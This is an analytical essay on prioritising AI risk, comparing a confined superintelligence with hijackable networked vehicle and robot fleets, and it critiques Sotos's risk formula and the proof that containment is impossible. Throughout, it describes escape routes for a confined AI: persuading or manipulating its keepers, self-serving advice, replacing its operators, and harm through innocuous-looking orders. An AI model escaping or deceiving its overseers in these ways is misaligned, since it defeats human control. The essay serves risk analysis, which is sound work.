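# Which AI risk deserves priority, a confined superintelligence or many networked machines

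## The two scenarios and how risks are ranked

Researchers who study catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) tend to start from one of two scenarios. In one, developers isolate a single system that is far more capable than people, but it escapes or gets what it wants by influencing the people who talk to it. In the other, millions of cars, drones and robots share software and networks, so one flaw or one hostile controller can make them all dangerous at once. A foundation that can pay for one more research team, or a regulator that can hire one more group of inspectors, would have to decide whether the new people should work on containing a very capable AI or on stopping somebody from commandeering a few million cars. Very little published work compares the two scenarios. Most of the evidence bears on only one of them, so readers have to make the comparison themselves.

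### A superintelligence in a box

A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. The wording comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021) adopts it while arguing that people worry too much about superintelligence. A superintelligence is more capable than an artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do any intellectual task a person can. Confinement, or boxing, means keeping an AI cut off from networks and machines, either wholly or except for a monitored channel. *AI Boxing (Containment)*, an entry by Bloom and Multicore on a forum for AI safety researchers, describes the usual arrangement as isolation apart from limited communication with a human liaison.

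The scenario starts in a laboratory, where a developer trains the system, runs it on computers with no outside connection, and lets a few employees type questions and read the answers. The system would be of no use if nobody could read its output, so it has a channel to people from the first day. Its goals differ from the developer's in some way that testing missed.

The confined AI may escape through a technical fault in its isolation, such as a forgotten cable or a bug in the software that filters its output. It may also escape through the staff, by persuading one of them to connect it or by giving advice that looks useful but weakens the isolation if followed. Bloom and Multicore name the same two problems, keeping the AI from interacting with the world and keeping it from convincing its keepers to let it out.

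To cause harm after escaping, the system still needs effectors, meaning anything through which an intelligence changes the world, from words to weapons (Sotos calls them peripheral systems). In an example that Sotos retells from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), the machine designs a lethal microbe and then recruits or dupes human accomplices, who obtain the supplies and synthesise the organism. If the operators notice at this stage that the system is acting against their intentions but cannot stop or correct it, they have lost control. The plague then causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent collapse of civilisation.

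Sotos counts words among the effectors, citing Thomas Paine's *Common Sense*, a pamphlet that helped start the American Revolution. This complicates the design of a box, because an AI with no effectors can do no harm, as Sotos observes, but it can do no work either. An AI that answers questions already has one effector, and words alone are enough to make the accomplices in Bostrom's example act.

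### A fleet with one flaw

Networked physical machines are cars, drones, robots and similar devices that can move or apply force and that receive commands or updates over a network. A fleet is a large group of these machines that run the same software or are controlled by the same servers.

In this scenario, a manufacturer sells a million vehicles and updates them over the mobile network, because recalling them to a garage costs far more. Every vehicle runs the same code and accepts updates from the same servers. Then a programmer ships a defect, an intruder steals the credentials that authorise updates, or an AI that manages the fleet starts to act against its owner. Within hours, the bad command reaches every vehicle that is switched on, and they accelerate, swerve or lock up at the same time. Hospitals and fire services that can cope with a normal day's accidents get several years' worth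 in an afternoon. A competent criminal could cause this without a superintelligence. RAND, an American research organisation, has worked through a version with hijacked robots.

A fleet differs from a large number of separate machines because every machine in it shares the same flaw, so failures come together instead of independently. In an invented example, each of a million cars has a one-in-a-million chance per day of a dangerous fault. If the faults are independent, about one car fails on an average day and hardly anyone notices. If one shared flaw has the same daily chance of causing the fault in every car at once, the long-run average is still one failure a day, but all million cars fail together, roughly once in 2,700 years. Accident statistics would be of little help here, since a fleet with such a flaw could go decades without an accident.

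The hard part of this scenario is explaining how a deadly attack becomes an existential catastrophe. Batteries go flat, tyres burst, and survivors can cut the power to the servers. A fleet could keep up an attack for months only if people or machines charged and repaired it. If people didn't do that work, the scenario would need a self-sufficient AI, one that could keep its power, chips and machines running without human labour. A fleet of weapons might do enough damage in the first hours to make repair irrelevant, but that seems unlikely for ordinary cars and delivery robots. An attack by those would probably kill a great many people, but civilisation would survive.

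### Connection and machine count

The two scenarios differ in how connected the AI is and in how many physical machines exist for anybody to misuse. Either can change without the other, which gives four combinations.

| | Few networked physical machines | Many networked physical machines |
|---|---|---|
| Confined AI | A sealed system answers chemists' questions in a world of hand-driven cars | The same sealed system, with driverless cars and delivery drones in the streets outside |
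| Connected AI | Thousands of software agents write code, send mail and move money from data centres | One AI dispatches and updates every robot that a large manufacturer has sold |

A better box keeps an AI confined, while security work on vehicles and robots makes each machine harder to hijack without reducing their number. The benefits overlap only in part. If the box fails, a well-secured fleet keeps the escaped AI from using those machines, but does nothing to stop the microbe. If the box holds, the same security still protects against criminals and hostile states.

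Many connected software agents without bodies fit neither scenario. They are no longer confined, because they have network access, and they don't drive vehicles. The AI agents that left their test environments in 2026 ended up in this position. A funder who considers only the two scenarios will set aside no money for such agents, which is a fair objection to limiting the choice to two.

### Where the idea of the confined machine came from

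*AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments that the researcher Luke Muehlhauser published as lukeprog (2012), lists Karel Čapek's 1921 play *R.U.R.*, in which robots grow in power and intelligence and kill everyone but one person. The idea of a confined machine came later and has a more mathematical origin. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the statistician I. J. Good (1966), opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. In a passage quoted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), Good reasoned that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It would design an even better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. People would then need to invent nothing further, provided that the machine was docile enough to explain how to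 control it.

Much depended on that proviso, and Good returned to it in 1970. As lukeprog records, some people had proposed keeping a hand on the power switch. Good answered that the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and prefer older men who would not fear for their jobs. Later it could replace the operators with robots, leaving nobody to switch it off. Good's machine starts out only giving advice and ends up with robots, so his story combines the two scenarios. He concluded that people had to watch the machine's motivation. Cade, another writer in the timeline, had seen a different difficulty in 1966. A government must either restrict the data it gives such a machine and get worse decisions, or restrict nothing and give up control of the country.

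According to the mathematician and novelist Vinge, the engineer Eric Drexler accepted that superhuman intelligences were coming and were a threat, but still thought rules or physical barriers could confine them so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge called this "intrinsically impractical". He compared it to being locked in your house with a narrow data link to masters who think a million times more slowly than you do. Over some years of your own time, he argued, you would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set you free. At that ratio, one minute for the masters is nearly two years for the prisoner. The analogy has a gap, though, because speed gives the prisoner time to plan, but news from outside still arrives at the masters' pace, and a plan for manipulating people presumably needs some evidence of how they react.

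Vinge argued that built-in rules strict enough to be safe would leave a machine clearly less capable than unrestricted ones, and that human competition would favour the unrestricted ones. This objection does not depend on speed. Competition also discourages confinement, because an isolated system is less useful to its owner. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* later made the subject widely known. According to Sotos, Bostrom held that a superintelligence could foresee and evade every defence people devised against it. Bostrom therefore treated confinement as at most a supplement to giving the system the right goals.

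None of these writers compared a confined superintelligence with many networked machines, though Vinge remarked that if networks spread into enough embedded devices, it might seem as if "our artifacts as a whole had suddenly wakened". Drexler (2018) moved away from the idea of a single machine, arguing in a talk that the many AI systems already in existence, some of them better than people at particular tasks, should change how researchers expect superintelligent AI to emerge and function.

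### What it means to rank a risk higher

People who say that one risk "matters more" than another may be using any of several measures. Some of the disagreement over whether a confined superintelligence or many networked machines should take priority goes away once they say which one they mean.

Probability and severity are the familiar criteria for ranking risks. The expected harm of a catastrophe is its probability multiplied by the harm it would do, so an unlikely catastrophe can still rank above a likelier one if it would do enough harm. lukeprog quotes Good, who argued in 1970 that even if the chance of an ultraintelligent machine arriving soon was small, the repercussions would be so enormous, for good or bad, that people should already be discussing it.

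Priority also depends on how soon a danger will arrive and how long the defence against it will take to build. Work on a risk forty years off has to start now if the defence will take all forty years to build, even though a risk five years off seems more pressing. Forecasts of arrival have a mixed record. Good thought it more probable than not that somebody would build his machine within the twentieth century. Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised to see greater-than-human intelligence before 2005 or after 2030, and that period has not yet ended.

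Funders also look at tractability, which is how much a given amount of effort would reduce the risk, and at neglectedness, which is how little effort others already put in. Even a huge risk may deserve little more than exploratory research if nobody knows how to reduce it. Neglectedness matters because the first people to work on a problem usually solve the easy parts.

The last distinction is between absolute and added risk. Absolute risk is the total chance of catastrophe once a factor is present. Added risk is how much the factor increases that chance, given the risks already there. For illustration, suppose other dangers give civilisation a 50% chance of ending this century, and a new technology carries an independent 20% chance of ending it. The combined risk is 60%, so the technology adds 10 percentage points. In general, a factor with probability *p*, on top of existing risk *R*, adds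 *p*(1 − *R*). Sotos bases his case on added risk, arguing that a superintelligence adds little because people already control the means to end civilisation.

Added risk can also be negative. In a 1988 passage quoted by lukeprog, the roboticist Hans Moravec granted that intelligent machines threaten human existence but wanted them anyway, because a more competent culture would deal better with asteroids and deadly viruses. The formula also assumes that risks are independent, but our two scenarios aren't, because a badly secured fleet is more dangerous if a superintelligence has escaped.

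In this example of the funder's choice, **every figure is invented**. Suppose that over the next thirty years a confined superintelligence adds a 10% chance of catastrophe and a fleet takeover adds 2%, and assume for now that the two catastrophes would be equally bad. One unit of effort is a million dollars. Others have already spent 1,000 units on the superintelligence and 20 on fleets. In both fields, each doubling of total effort removes a tenth of the remaining risk.

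Doubling the work on superintelligence takes 1,000 units and lowers the risk from 10% to 9%, or 0.001 percentage points per unit. Doubling the work on fleets takes 20 units and lowers that risk from 2% to 1.8%, or 0.01 percentage points per unit. On average over a doubling, a unit therefore reduces the smaller risk ten times as much as the larger one, and the ratio is the same for the next unit alone. Fleets come out ahead only because they have received less work. If both fields had already received 1,000 units, the next unit would reduce the superintelligence risk five times as much as the fleet risk.

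The most doubtful assumption is that the two catastrophes would be equally harmful. Suppose the superintelligence would kill all eight billion people and the fleet would kill 80 million. Counting only people now alive, the first outcome is a hundred times as bad, so the next unit should go to the superintelligence, where it would do ten times as much good. On these figures, the two options break even if a superintelligence catastrophe is ten times as bad as a fleet catastrophe. A funder who thinks hijacked machines could end civilisation would therefore pay for fleet security, while one who expects the machines' batteries to run out first would pay for work on confinement.

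## Sotos's calculation of what a superintelligence adds

In 2021 John Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel with a master's degree in AI, tried to calculate how much danger a superintelligence would add to a world where people can already end civilisation. He concluded that it would add very little, and that concerns about it were "at most secondary, and possibly superfluous". Few others have argued so directly about which risk should come first, and his formula is simple enough to check with a calculator. His conclusion holds for some reasonable inputs but fails badly for others.

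### Minds and what they control

Sotos splits every threat into a central system, which has some degree of intelligence, and the peripheral systems, or effectors, that it controls. He compares a central system with no effectors to a patient with locked-in syndrome, who is awake but unable to act on the world. Effectors can kill without any intelligence controlling them, as an asteroid would.

The medical comparison also explains why he counts words as an effector. Locked-in patients lose most of their ability to produce words, so a machine that can still talk isn't locked in. Words have also helped to start every war in history, and the people who used them were far less intelligent than a superintelligence. His guarantee of harmlessness therefore doesn't cover a confined machine that answers questions. The calculation doesn't cover whether the machine's box would hold.

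On this view, a person's intelligence is a poor predictor of how dangerous they are. Stalin was not superintelligent, but he was able to kill about a million people in 1937 and 1938 through the Soviet security apparatus, which he could not have done from Switzerland. Sotos wants defenders to assume the worst about the mind and make the effectors around it as hard to misuse as Switzerland's.

He then adds a third kind of actor, the savant, which is software that greatly outperforms people in one or a few domains, such as a pocket calculator or a program that predicts how proteins fold. He argues that every threat from a superintelligence has an earlier version with a human in charge, because a malevolent person with good savant software can already use the effectors that a superintelligence would find on its first day. He expects malevolent people with savant software and their own laboratories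 to make a plague like the one in Bostrom's example before a superintelligence does.

He adds that savants for biology *must* come before a superintelligence, because a superintelligence has to excel in biology along with everything else. That doesn't quite follow, because the definition guarantees only that the biological skill arrives no later than the superintelligence. If one general system acquired many skills at about the same time, defenders would have little or no time to practise on the narrow version.

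Sotos's point about delay is stronger. Even a machine that became superintelligent within minutes and immediately had a perfect plan would need time to carry it out. If the plan needed a radio transmitter every thousand feet across the world, somebody would still have to make and install the transmitters. Sotos calls this interval a "vulnerability window", during which people could frustrate the plan if they had prepared beforehand. He therefore considers Bostrom's pessimism about human defences a dangerous invitation to give up. He does not estimate how long the window would last. It would also be much less useful if nobody noticed anything wrong, and a machine that ordered ordinary goods from ordinary suppliers might not attract much notice.

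### The formula

The mathematics comes from an earlier paper, Sotos's *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), which tries to explain why astronomers have heard from no other civilisation in the galaxy. Sotos proposed that civilisations die out soon after they discover cheap ways to destroy themselves.

Suppose that N people can each end civilisation, and that each has the same probability P of doing so in any given year. Civilisation survives the year only if none of them does it, which has probability (1 − P)^N. It survives y years with probability (1 − P)^(N × y). Setting that equal to one half and solving for y gives the median lifetime:

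median lifetime in years = ln(0.5) / (N × ln(1 − P))

For small P this is close to 0.7 / (N × P), so doubling either number halves the lifetime.

Sotos assumes that 3,000 molecular biologists know how to collapse civilisation and that each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of doing it. On these figures, civilisation's median lifetime is 231 years, and there is a 5% chance of collapse within the first 17 years.

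Sotos treats a superintelligence as the 3,001st member of the group, with the same one-in-a-million chance. The median falls by 28 days. If there were already 30,000 biologists, the median would be 23 years and the superintelligence would shorten it by less than seven hours. The loss shrinks roughly with the square of N. One factor of N comes from the newcomer's smaller share of the total danger. The other comes from civilisation having less time left to lose, so the smaller loss is little reassurance.

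### A superintelligence that wants people dead

Sotos treats a superintelligence that is more dangerous than one molecular biologist as an equivalent number of biologists. A machine with a hundred times the usual P counts as a hundred biologists, which he calls "hardly a newsworthy event". By his own formula, however, it would shorten the 231 years by about seven.

He then considers a machine that is "massively more murderous than humans". In a 2008 survey, scholars of existential risk estimated a 5% chance that a superintelligence would kill a billion people before 2100. Spread evenly over the 92 years, that is about 0.06% a year, and adding it to 3,000 biologists would lower the median from 231 years to about 195. Sotos concedes far more to the opposing view by giving his hostile machine 5% *per year*, which makes it equivalent to 50,000 biologists. He says, without further argument, that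 a world with 50,000 such people is closer and more likely than software that wants to kill everybody.

Sotos doesn't calculate how this hostile machine affects the median lifetime, so the figures in the last three columns below come from putting the machine into his formula, with P for people kept at one in a million.

| People able to end civilisation | Median lifetime without the machine | Median lifetime with it | Risk it adds in the first year | Risk it adds over 20 years |
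|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 231 years | about 13 years | 5.0 percentage points | 60 percentage points |
| 30,000 | 23 years | about 8.5 years | 4.9 percentage points | 35 percentage points |
| 180,000 | 3.8 years | about 3.0 years | 4.2 percentage points | 2 percentage points |

With 3,000 people, the machine accounts for nearly all the danger. Making all the biologists harmless would raise the median only from about 13 years to 13.5, while removing the machine would return it to 231. With 180,000 people, removing the machine would add less than a year to the median, while making the people harmless would add more than ten. The two dangers are about equal when N, the number of people, is 50,000. In general, a machine k times as dangerous as one person makes up about k / (N + k) of the yearly danger, so it outweighs all the people together whenever k is larger than N.

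The last column shows what Sotos calls a ceiling effect. Total risk can't exceed 100%, so in his words, "No superintelligence can bring more risk than humans leave open." He illustrates it with 3,000 unscrupulous biologists who have a 99% chance of ending civilisation within 20 years, which leaves at most 1% for the machine. This is true, but the illustration assumes a much higher risk per biologist than his main example. To reach 99%, each biologist would need an annual chance of about 77 in a million. At the original one in a million, the 3,000 have about a 6% chance of ending civilisation in 20 years, which leaves 94% open.

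### The guesses behind the numbers

The calculation depends heavily on N, which Sotos has no good way of counting. His proxy for biotechnology, the 180,000 in the table, is roughly the number of people named on five or more scientific papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. Someone can publish such papers without knowing nearly enough to end civilisation. Sotos wrote in the 2017 paper that the number of people actually engineering artificial organisms was "certainly far smaller".

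A crude calculation can check this. Suppose all 180,000 had the ability from the start of 2016, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of using it every year. Civilisation would then have had about a one-in-seven chance of surviving to October 2026. Its survival counts against that combination of numbers, but only survivors can make this calculation, and people disagree about how much that should weaken the evidence.

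The 2017 paper also includes a version of the formula in which N grows by a steady percentage. If N started at the original 3,000 and grew by 2% a year, the median would drop from 231 years to about 86. Growth helps Sotos's case, because the later a superintelligence arrives, the more people will already be able to do what it could do. At 2%, though, N would take about 140 years to reach the 50,000 needed to match his hostile machine. He is relying instead on sudden breakthroughs in biology, which he says have happened with "remarkable frequency".

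P is also a guess. Sotos says one in a million is probably too low, while his earlier paper also tries one in ten million and one in a billion. None of these figures comes from data on how often capable people attempt such a thing. If P is one in ten million, even 180,000 people give a median of 38 years, and the hostile machine cuts that to 10. The machine then accounts for about three quarters of the yearly danger instead of a little over a fifth. Changing P by a factor of ten, within the range Sotos has used, is therefore enough to reverse the order of the two risks.

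Another of Sotos's examples counts more directly against his position. He allows that an attacker may need money to hire scientists and buy equipment, as well as knowledge. If the price is a billion dollars, 2,755 people and families can afford it, and the median lifetime is 251 years. Sotos then supposes that one of them has a 15% chance per year of carrying out the attack, which cuts the median by 98%, to 4.2 years. He means this as a warning about people, but the arithmetic is the same if the one determined entity among thousands of mostly harmless ones is a machine.

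In the 2017 paper, Sotos had already considered the limiting case. If a single entity is certain to act, the median lifetime is zero, no matter how many others there are. His later method of expressing a dangerous entity's risk as an equivalent number of biologists works only up to an annual probability of about 10%. It therefore doesn't cover a machine that will almost certainly act once it can, which is the case that most worries people who study superintelligence. In a world with 3,000 biologists who each have a one-in-a-million annual chance of acting, such a machine would add 99.7 percentage points of risk in its first year.

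The formula also assumes that the first attack always succeeds. Sotos contrasts his model with a 2013 model by the researcher Cooper, which gave a mean lifetime of 8,000 years. Attacks in Cooper's model killed about half the population on average, and humanity counted as extinct only when fewer than 4,000 people were left. The models differ in other ways, so the gap between their results doesn't show how much this assumption matters. But assuming that no attacker fails and no society recovers makes the human danger look larger, and the ceiling argument depends on that danger being large.

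Sotos defines collapse as a profound loss of technology, to about the point where people could no longer send signals to other stars. The loss need not be permanent, and survivors might rebuild. If a plague would leave survivors and a superintelligence would leave nobody, a funder might reasonably treat the superintelligence as much worse, but Sotos's calculation counts each as one ended civilisation.

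### When the machine changes other people's chances

The formula multiplies everyone's chances together, which is valid only if they act independently. A confined superintelligence that gives advice would clearly break that assumption, because it could make thousands of people more capable even if it never harmed anyone itself.

Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, bases his whole case on this possibility (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). He argues that the basic danger is the power such machines would confer, whether people use it or the machines do. His argument draws on what Bostrom calls the vulnerable world hypothesis, that there may be an undiscovered technology that is cheap, easy to make and capable of ending humanity. Nobody knows whether one exists. If it does, a superintelligence could find it centuries earlier than people would have and reduce the expertise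 needed to use it.

Nielsen doesn't use Sotos's formula, but it can easily express his argument. If advice from a perfectly obedient superintelligence with no chance of attacking anyone raised N, the number of people able to end civilisation, from 3,000 to 30,000, civilisation's median lifetime would fall from 231 years to 23. Sotos got 28 days for a superintelligence because he added one to N, but the more serious effect could be to multiply N.

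A superintelligence might also raise the average P. Nielsen's main example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some of them trained scientists. Its leaders set out to bring about the apocalypse. They killed dozens of people and injured or affected thousands, but did not come close to ending civilisation. In Sotos's terms, the cult did not count towards N because it lacked the ability. A machine that supplied that ability would add people to N whose chance of acting is much higher than one in a million.

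Sotos could answer that savant software will do this first, and that Nielsen has only restated Sotos's argument with a more capable machine. That reply is partly right, since Nielsen accepts that his concern is about scientific ingenuity in general. But a lot of software is neither a savant nor a superintelligence. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes how large language models could spread expert knowledge to more potential attackers. Those models handle too many subjects to be savants, but they don't greatly exceed people in virtually all of them, as a superintelligence would. If it is broad systems like these that increase N, then work on general AI and work on biological risk overlap, and a funder can't cleanly choose one over the other.

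Nielsen thinks that work on confining machines and giving them the right goals reduces some dangers but also makes AI easier to sell, and so speeds up the arrival of the capabilities he fears. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that made ChatGPT far more polite and helped make it a success, which in turn helped start an expensive race. Other developers, armies and intelligence agencies can then build versions with fewer restraints. In a postscript written two months later, he says he isn't against controlling these machines, only against mistaking control for safety. He would rather people strengthened governance and defences outside the AI companies. Asked what exactly they should do, he writes "I wish I knew", which gives the funder little guidance.

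Conversely, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) argue in *AI Risk Skepticism* that a safe superintelligence might solve all the other existential threats, so money spent on making it safe indirectly pays for work on the rest. Their argument is a general reply to people who want to put pandemics, wars or climate change first. An earlier paper with the same short title, *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), made the point more briefly a few months before Sotos published. Replies that name Sotos are hard to find.

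In a footnote, Sotos rejects the idea of building a benevolent superintelligence to protect humanity, comparing it to building God and calling it "the pinnacle of hubris". But his formula implies that even an unreliable one could help. If, for illustration, it carried its own 5% annual risk but halved the danger from 180,000 people, the median lifetime would rise from 3.8 years to about 4.9. The more dangerous people are, the more useful a machine that restrained them would be, even a fairly bad one. This doesn't show that anybody can build such a machine, but the very large N that Sotos needs in order to dismiss the risk from superintelligence also strengthens the argument for trying to build a safe one.

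### What Sotos puts first, and who counts in a robot fleet

Sotos gives priority to biotechnology and the narrow software that makes it easier to misuse, not to robots. His chart of threats includes "killer robots" that people may build with future savants, but he doesn't analyse them. He says slightly more about networks. The systems that produce and move food, water and energy are connected to the internet without the safeguards that surround nuclear weapons, and he worries that criminals or even amateurs could cause breakdowns of unknown severity. He also calls this risk debatable, because civilisation functioned well in 1995 without depending on the internet.

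Sotos advises reducing N by making effectors harder to misuse, and reducing P through social measures that make people less likely to try. Securing a fleet of robots would fit the first part. But success in reducing N would undermine his ranking. If biosecurity brought N down from 180,000 to 3,000, the hostile machine's share of the yearly danger would rise from a little over a fifth to well over nine tenths. His own formula therefore justifies putting off work on superintelligence only until the work he recommends starts to succeed, and preparing for superintelligence may take longer than that.

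Sotos also says that attention to superintelligence distracts people from nearer dangers. Swoboda and colleagues examine a popular version of this complaint, which says the neglected problems are misinformation, bias and loss of privacy. They find no evidence that talk of existential risk causes the investment boom that critics blame on it, and they point out that more investment could support work on both present and future problems. Sotos's argument has a similar gap. He assumes that resources are limited, but he doesn't show that the people who study superintelligence would otherwise work on biosecurity. Some of them are presumably computer scientists who could contribute little in a laboratory.

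Applying Sotos's formula to robots requires deciding whom N should count. The United States and Russia have thousands of warheads, but Sotos sets N for nuclear war at about 2, for the leaders of the two countries. He counts only people who have, or can get, both the weapon and the means of delivering it. By the same rule, a fleet of a million robots adds to N only the people who can command it, and another million robots on the same servers would not raise the count. Those people include employees who can send an update to every machine, officials who can order those employees to do so, and intruders who can take over the servers.

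The number of robots instead helps determine whether those people belong in N, which includes only people who can end civilisation. A fleet of hijacked cars and delivery robots probably couldn't do that, however many people it might kill, and in that case N for the fleet is zero. If fleets became deadly enough to end civilisation, everybody able to command one would enter N at once.

Even then, the risk would depend heavily on who they are. Twelve trusted engineers, each with a one-in-a-million chance per year, would shorten the 231-year median by about eleven months. A flaw that let any competent intruder take over the fleet could add thousands of people the day it was published, and a good patch could remove most of them again. N for a fleet could therefore jump or fall within days, whereas N for biotechnology rises as people learn skills, which they don't forget. An average over several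 years would be a poor measure of the danger from a fleet on a bad day.

An objection to Nielsen raises a case that Sotos's formula can't handle so easily. A reader commenting on the copy of *ASI existential risk* on the forum LessWrong pointed out that AI might kill everyone without any special technology. AIs could run robots much like today's, along with more and more of the infrastructure, until one day they all colluded to deprive people of basic needs. If none of these systems could end civilisation alone, counting them separately would add nothing to N, even though they could end it by colluding.

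## A proof and a fault tree about containing a superintelligence

Sotos's formula takes the probability of a superintelligence attacking as given, but that probability depends partly on whether anybody can keep it confined. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argued mathematically that total containment is impossible in principle. Their theorem is sound, but it concerns a perfect checking program and leaves open whether a particular box would hold a particular machine. On its own, it therefore doesn't justify ruling out funding for confinement. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, took a more practical approach and mapped containment as one of the safeguards that would have to fail for a catastrophe to occur.

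### The halting problem

The proof builds on a result from the 1930s, when Alan Turing and Alonzo Church each showed that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Mathematicians therefore describe this question, known as the halting problem, as undecidable.

Running the program settles whether it will stop only if it does. If it is still going after a year, it may stop tomorrow or never.

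A short argument rules out cleverer methods too. If somebody had a perfect halting-checker, they could use it to write a program, Contrary, that takes the text of any program and checks whether that program would stop when given its own text. Contrary then runs forever if the checker predicts that the program would stop, and stops if the checker predicts that it wouldn't. When Contrary is given its own text, it does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so a perfect checker can't exist.

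### From stopping to doing harm

Alfonseca and colleagues imagine a function, Harm(R, D), that examines any program R with any input D and decides whether running it would harm people. A control program would block whatever Harm flagged and allow everything else. To show that nobody can write Harm, they construct a very small program:

    HaltHarm(T, I):
        run program T on input I
        harm humans

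The last line runs only if T finishes. T does no damage along the way, so HaltHarm harms people exactly when T stops on input I. We could therefore use a perfect harm-checker to find out whether any program stops, by substituting that program for T and checking whether HaltHarm is harmful. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so a perfect harm-checker is impossible too.

For example, Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A short program could check the even numbers in order and stop at the first counterexample. If a final line then released poison gas, the program would be dangerous if and only if the conjecture is false. A perfect harm-checker would have to settle the conjecture to determine whether this program of about a dozen lines is safe.

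Alfonseca and colleagues extend the argument from programs in general to a superintelligence by assuming that such a machine can run any program that any computer can run, and that its programming language includes at least one explicit operation that harms humans. They conclude that containment is "incomputable", meaning that no single algorithm handles every case.

Synced (2021), an outlet that covers AI research, quoted Iyad Rahwan, one of the six researchers, on why he thought the containment algorithm was unusable. While it was running, its operators could not tell whether it was still analysing the threat or had stopped to contain the harmful AI. But operators could make the algorithm usable by setting a deadline and rejecting any program it had not cleared by then, though they would also reject some harmless programs.

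### What the theorem leaves open

A human inspector would see the line about poison gas and refuse to run the program, without needing to settle Goldbach's conjecture. This works in practice but fails the paper's definition, under which a machine is containable only if some strategy both blocks it when there is reason to predict harm and allows it to act otherwise. A checker that rejects every program it can't clear never lets a harmful one through, but it also rejects harmless ones.

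Alfonseca and colleagues concede some of this in the journal version, where they write that, at best, people will have to accept an error rate that is arbitrarily small but never zero. Their 2016 preprint lacks that paragraph, and its abstract describes containment as impossible, while the journal abstract uses the phrase "total containment". Neither version distinguishes a false alarm, which wastes a useful answer, from a missed danger, which could kill people, even though a checker can be cautious enough that all its errors are false alarms.

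The proof also assumes that an isolated computation is harmless. If T could hurt somebody while it ran, HaltHarm might do damage before T finished, and the argument would fail. Alfonseca and colleagues rule this out on the grounds that a Turing machine, the abstract computer in the proof, is isolated from the external world. Because the proof assumes that isolated machines are safe, it can't be evidence that isolating a machine is useless.

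The proof applies to any machine that can run any program and has one harmful operation available, whether or not the machine is intelligent. Synced reported that Alfonseca expects full control of AGI to be impossible too, but the same reasoning covers an ordinary laptop connected to something dangerous, or the computer in a driverless car. No algorithm can perfectly vet every possible software update for a fleet of such cars. The theorem therefore gives a funder no reason to prioritize one scenario over the other.

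Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people keep using their phones even though billions of programs run on connected machines without any formal guarantee. They doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, because machine learning makes a system's eventual behaviour harder to predict. This worry is reasonable, but it doesn't follow from their theorem.

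### The objection from particular programs

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), at the University of Cambridge, answered the paper within two months of its journal publication. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) traces the core of the argument to Henry Gordon Rice, who proved in 1953 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given behavioural property, unless all programs have that property or none do. CSER objects that engineers need to judge only the program they are about to run, not every possible program.

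CSER compares this with mathematics. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is entirely predictable. Engineers have also proved more ambitious results, including that an operating system correctly implements its specification. They use formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program behaves as intended, and they write the program to make the proof easier.

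Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks powerful AI can't be contained, reads the theorem just as narrowly. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he accepts that the 2016 proof succeeds, "but only for arbitrary programs". A stronger result would support his view, so his reading counts for more than a critic's would.

The 2021 paper already contains a partial reply. It accepts that formal verification works for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but argues that a superintelligence can't be so restricted. Such a machine would use a general-purpose programming language, have powerful sensors and take the state of the world as its input. People would want all of this if the machine were to help with epidemics or poverty.

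The point about language is weak, because the program that prints "I am not dangerous" can also be written in a general-purpose language. The point about the world is much stronger. Nobody has a specification of "does not harm humans" that covers epidemics and poverty, and a proof can only establish what its specification states. This difficulty is hidden in the theorem because the machine has a clearly labelled harmful operation. A real superintelligence might do harm through a long series of purchases, emails and laboratory orders that each look ordinary.

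CSER suggests that engineers could build an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines, and argues that a system that ran arbitrary programs for no reason would hardly count as superintelligent. This restriction would sacrifice much of what people want from software agents, which is to write new programs and run them. A developer could still vet each program an agent writes and refuse the unclear ones. CSER doesn't claim that this would be easy, and warns that complex programs may have unintended consequences even when no theorem prevents people from predicting them.

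Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with "busy beavers", which are Turing machines that write as many symbols as possible for their size before stopping. No algorithm can identify them at every size. Any given size may still be solvable, but the method has to grow more complex without limit as the machines grow. In 2021 they reported that the question was still unsettled for machines with just five internal states, and they argued that a superintelligence would be harder to inspect than that. They may be right, but busy beavers are the most extreme machines of their size, and a developer can choose a design that is easier to inspect.

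### What isolation costs

A confined AI's answers are an effector, so making the AI harmless in Sotos's sense would mean giving up its answers. Alfonseca and colleagues write that in the extreme case, keeping a superintelligence inside a Faraday cage (a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals) would forgo the enormous potential benefits of building it. *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, the Max Planck Society's press release for their paper, also describes a restricted AI as significantly less powerful.

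A developer could restrict the machine's communication channel instead of closing it. In 2012 Yampolskiy proposed letting the machine answer only yes or no. Each answer carries at most one bit of information, and twenty answers can pick one option out of about a million. A genetic sequence 1,000 letters long, with four possible letters at each position, takes 2,000 answers. The limit slows down getting the design of a vaccine as much as it slows down smuggling out the design of a microbe.

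Counting the bits a machine outputs also doesn't limit the harm they can cause. If an engineer asks whether a reactor is safe to start and the machine falsely answers yes, that one-bit answer can cause a disaster. Alfonseca and colleagues cite the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's role-played "AI box" experiment as a sign that a machine limited to answering questions could still manipulate the people it talks to.

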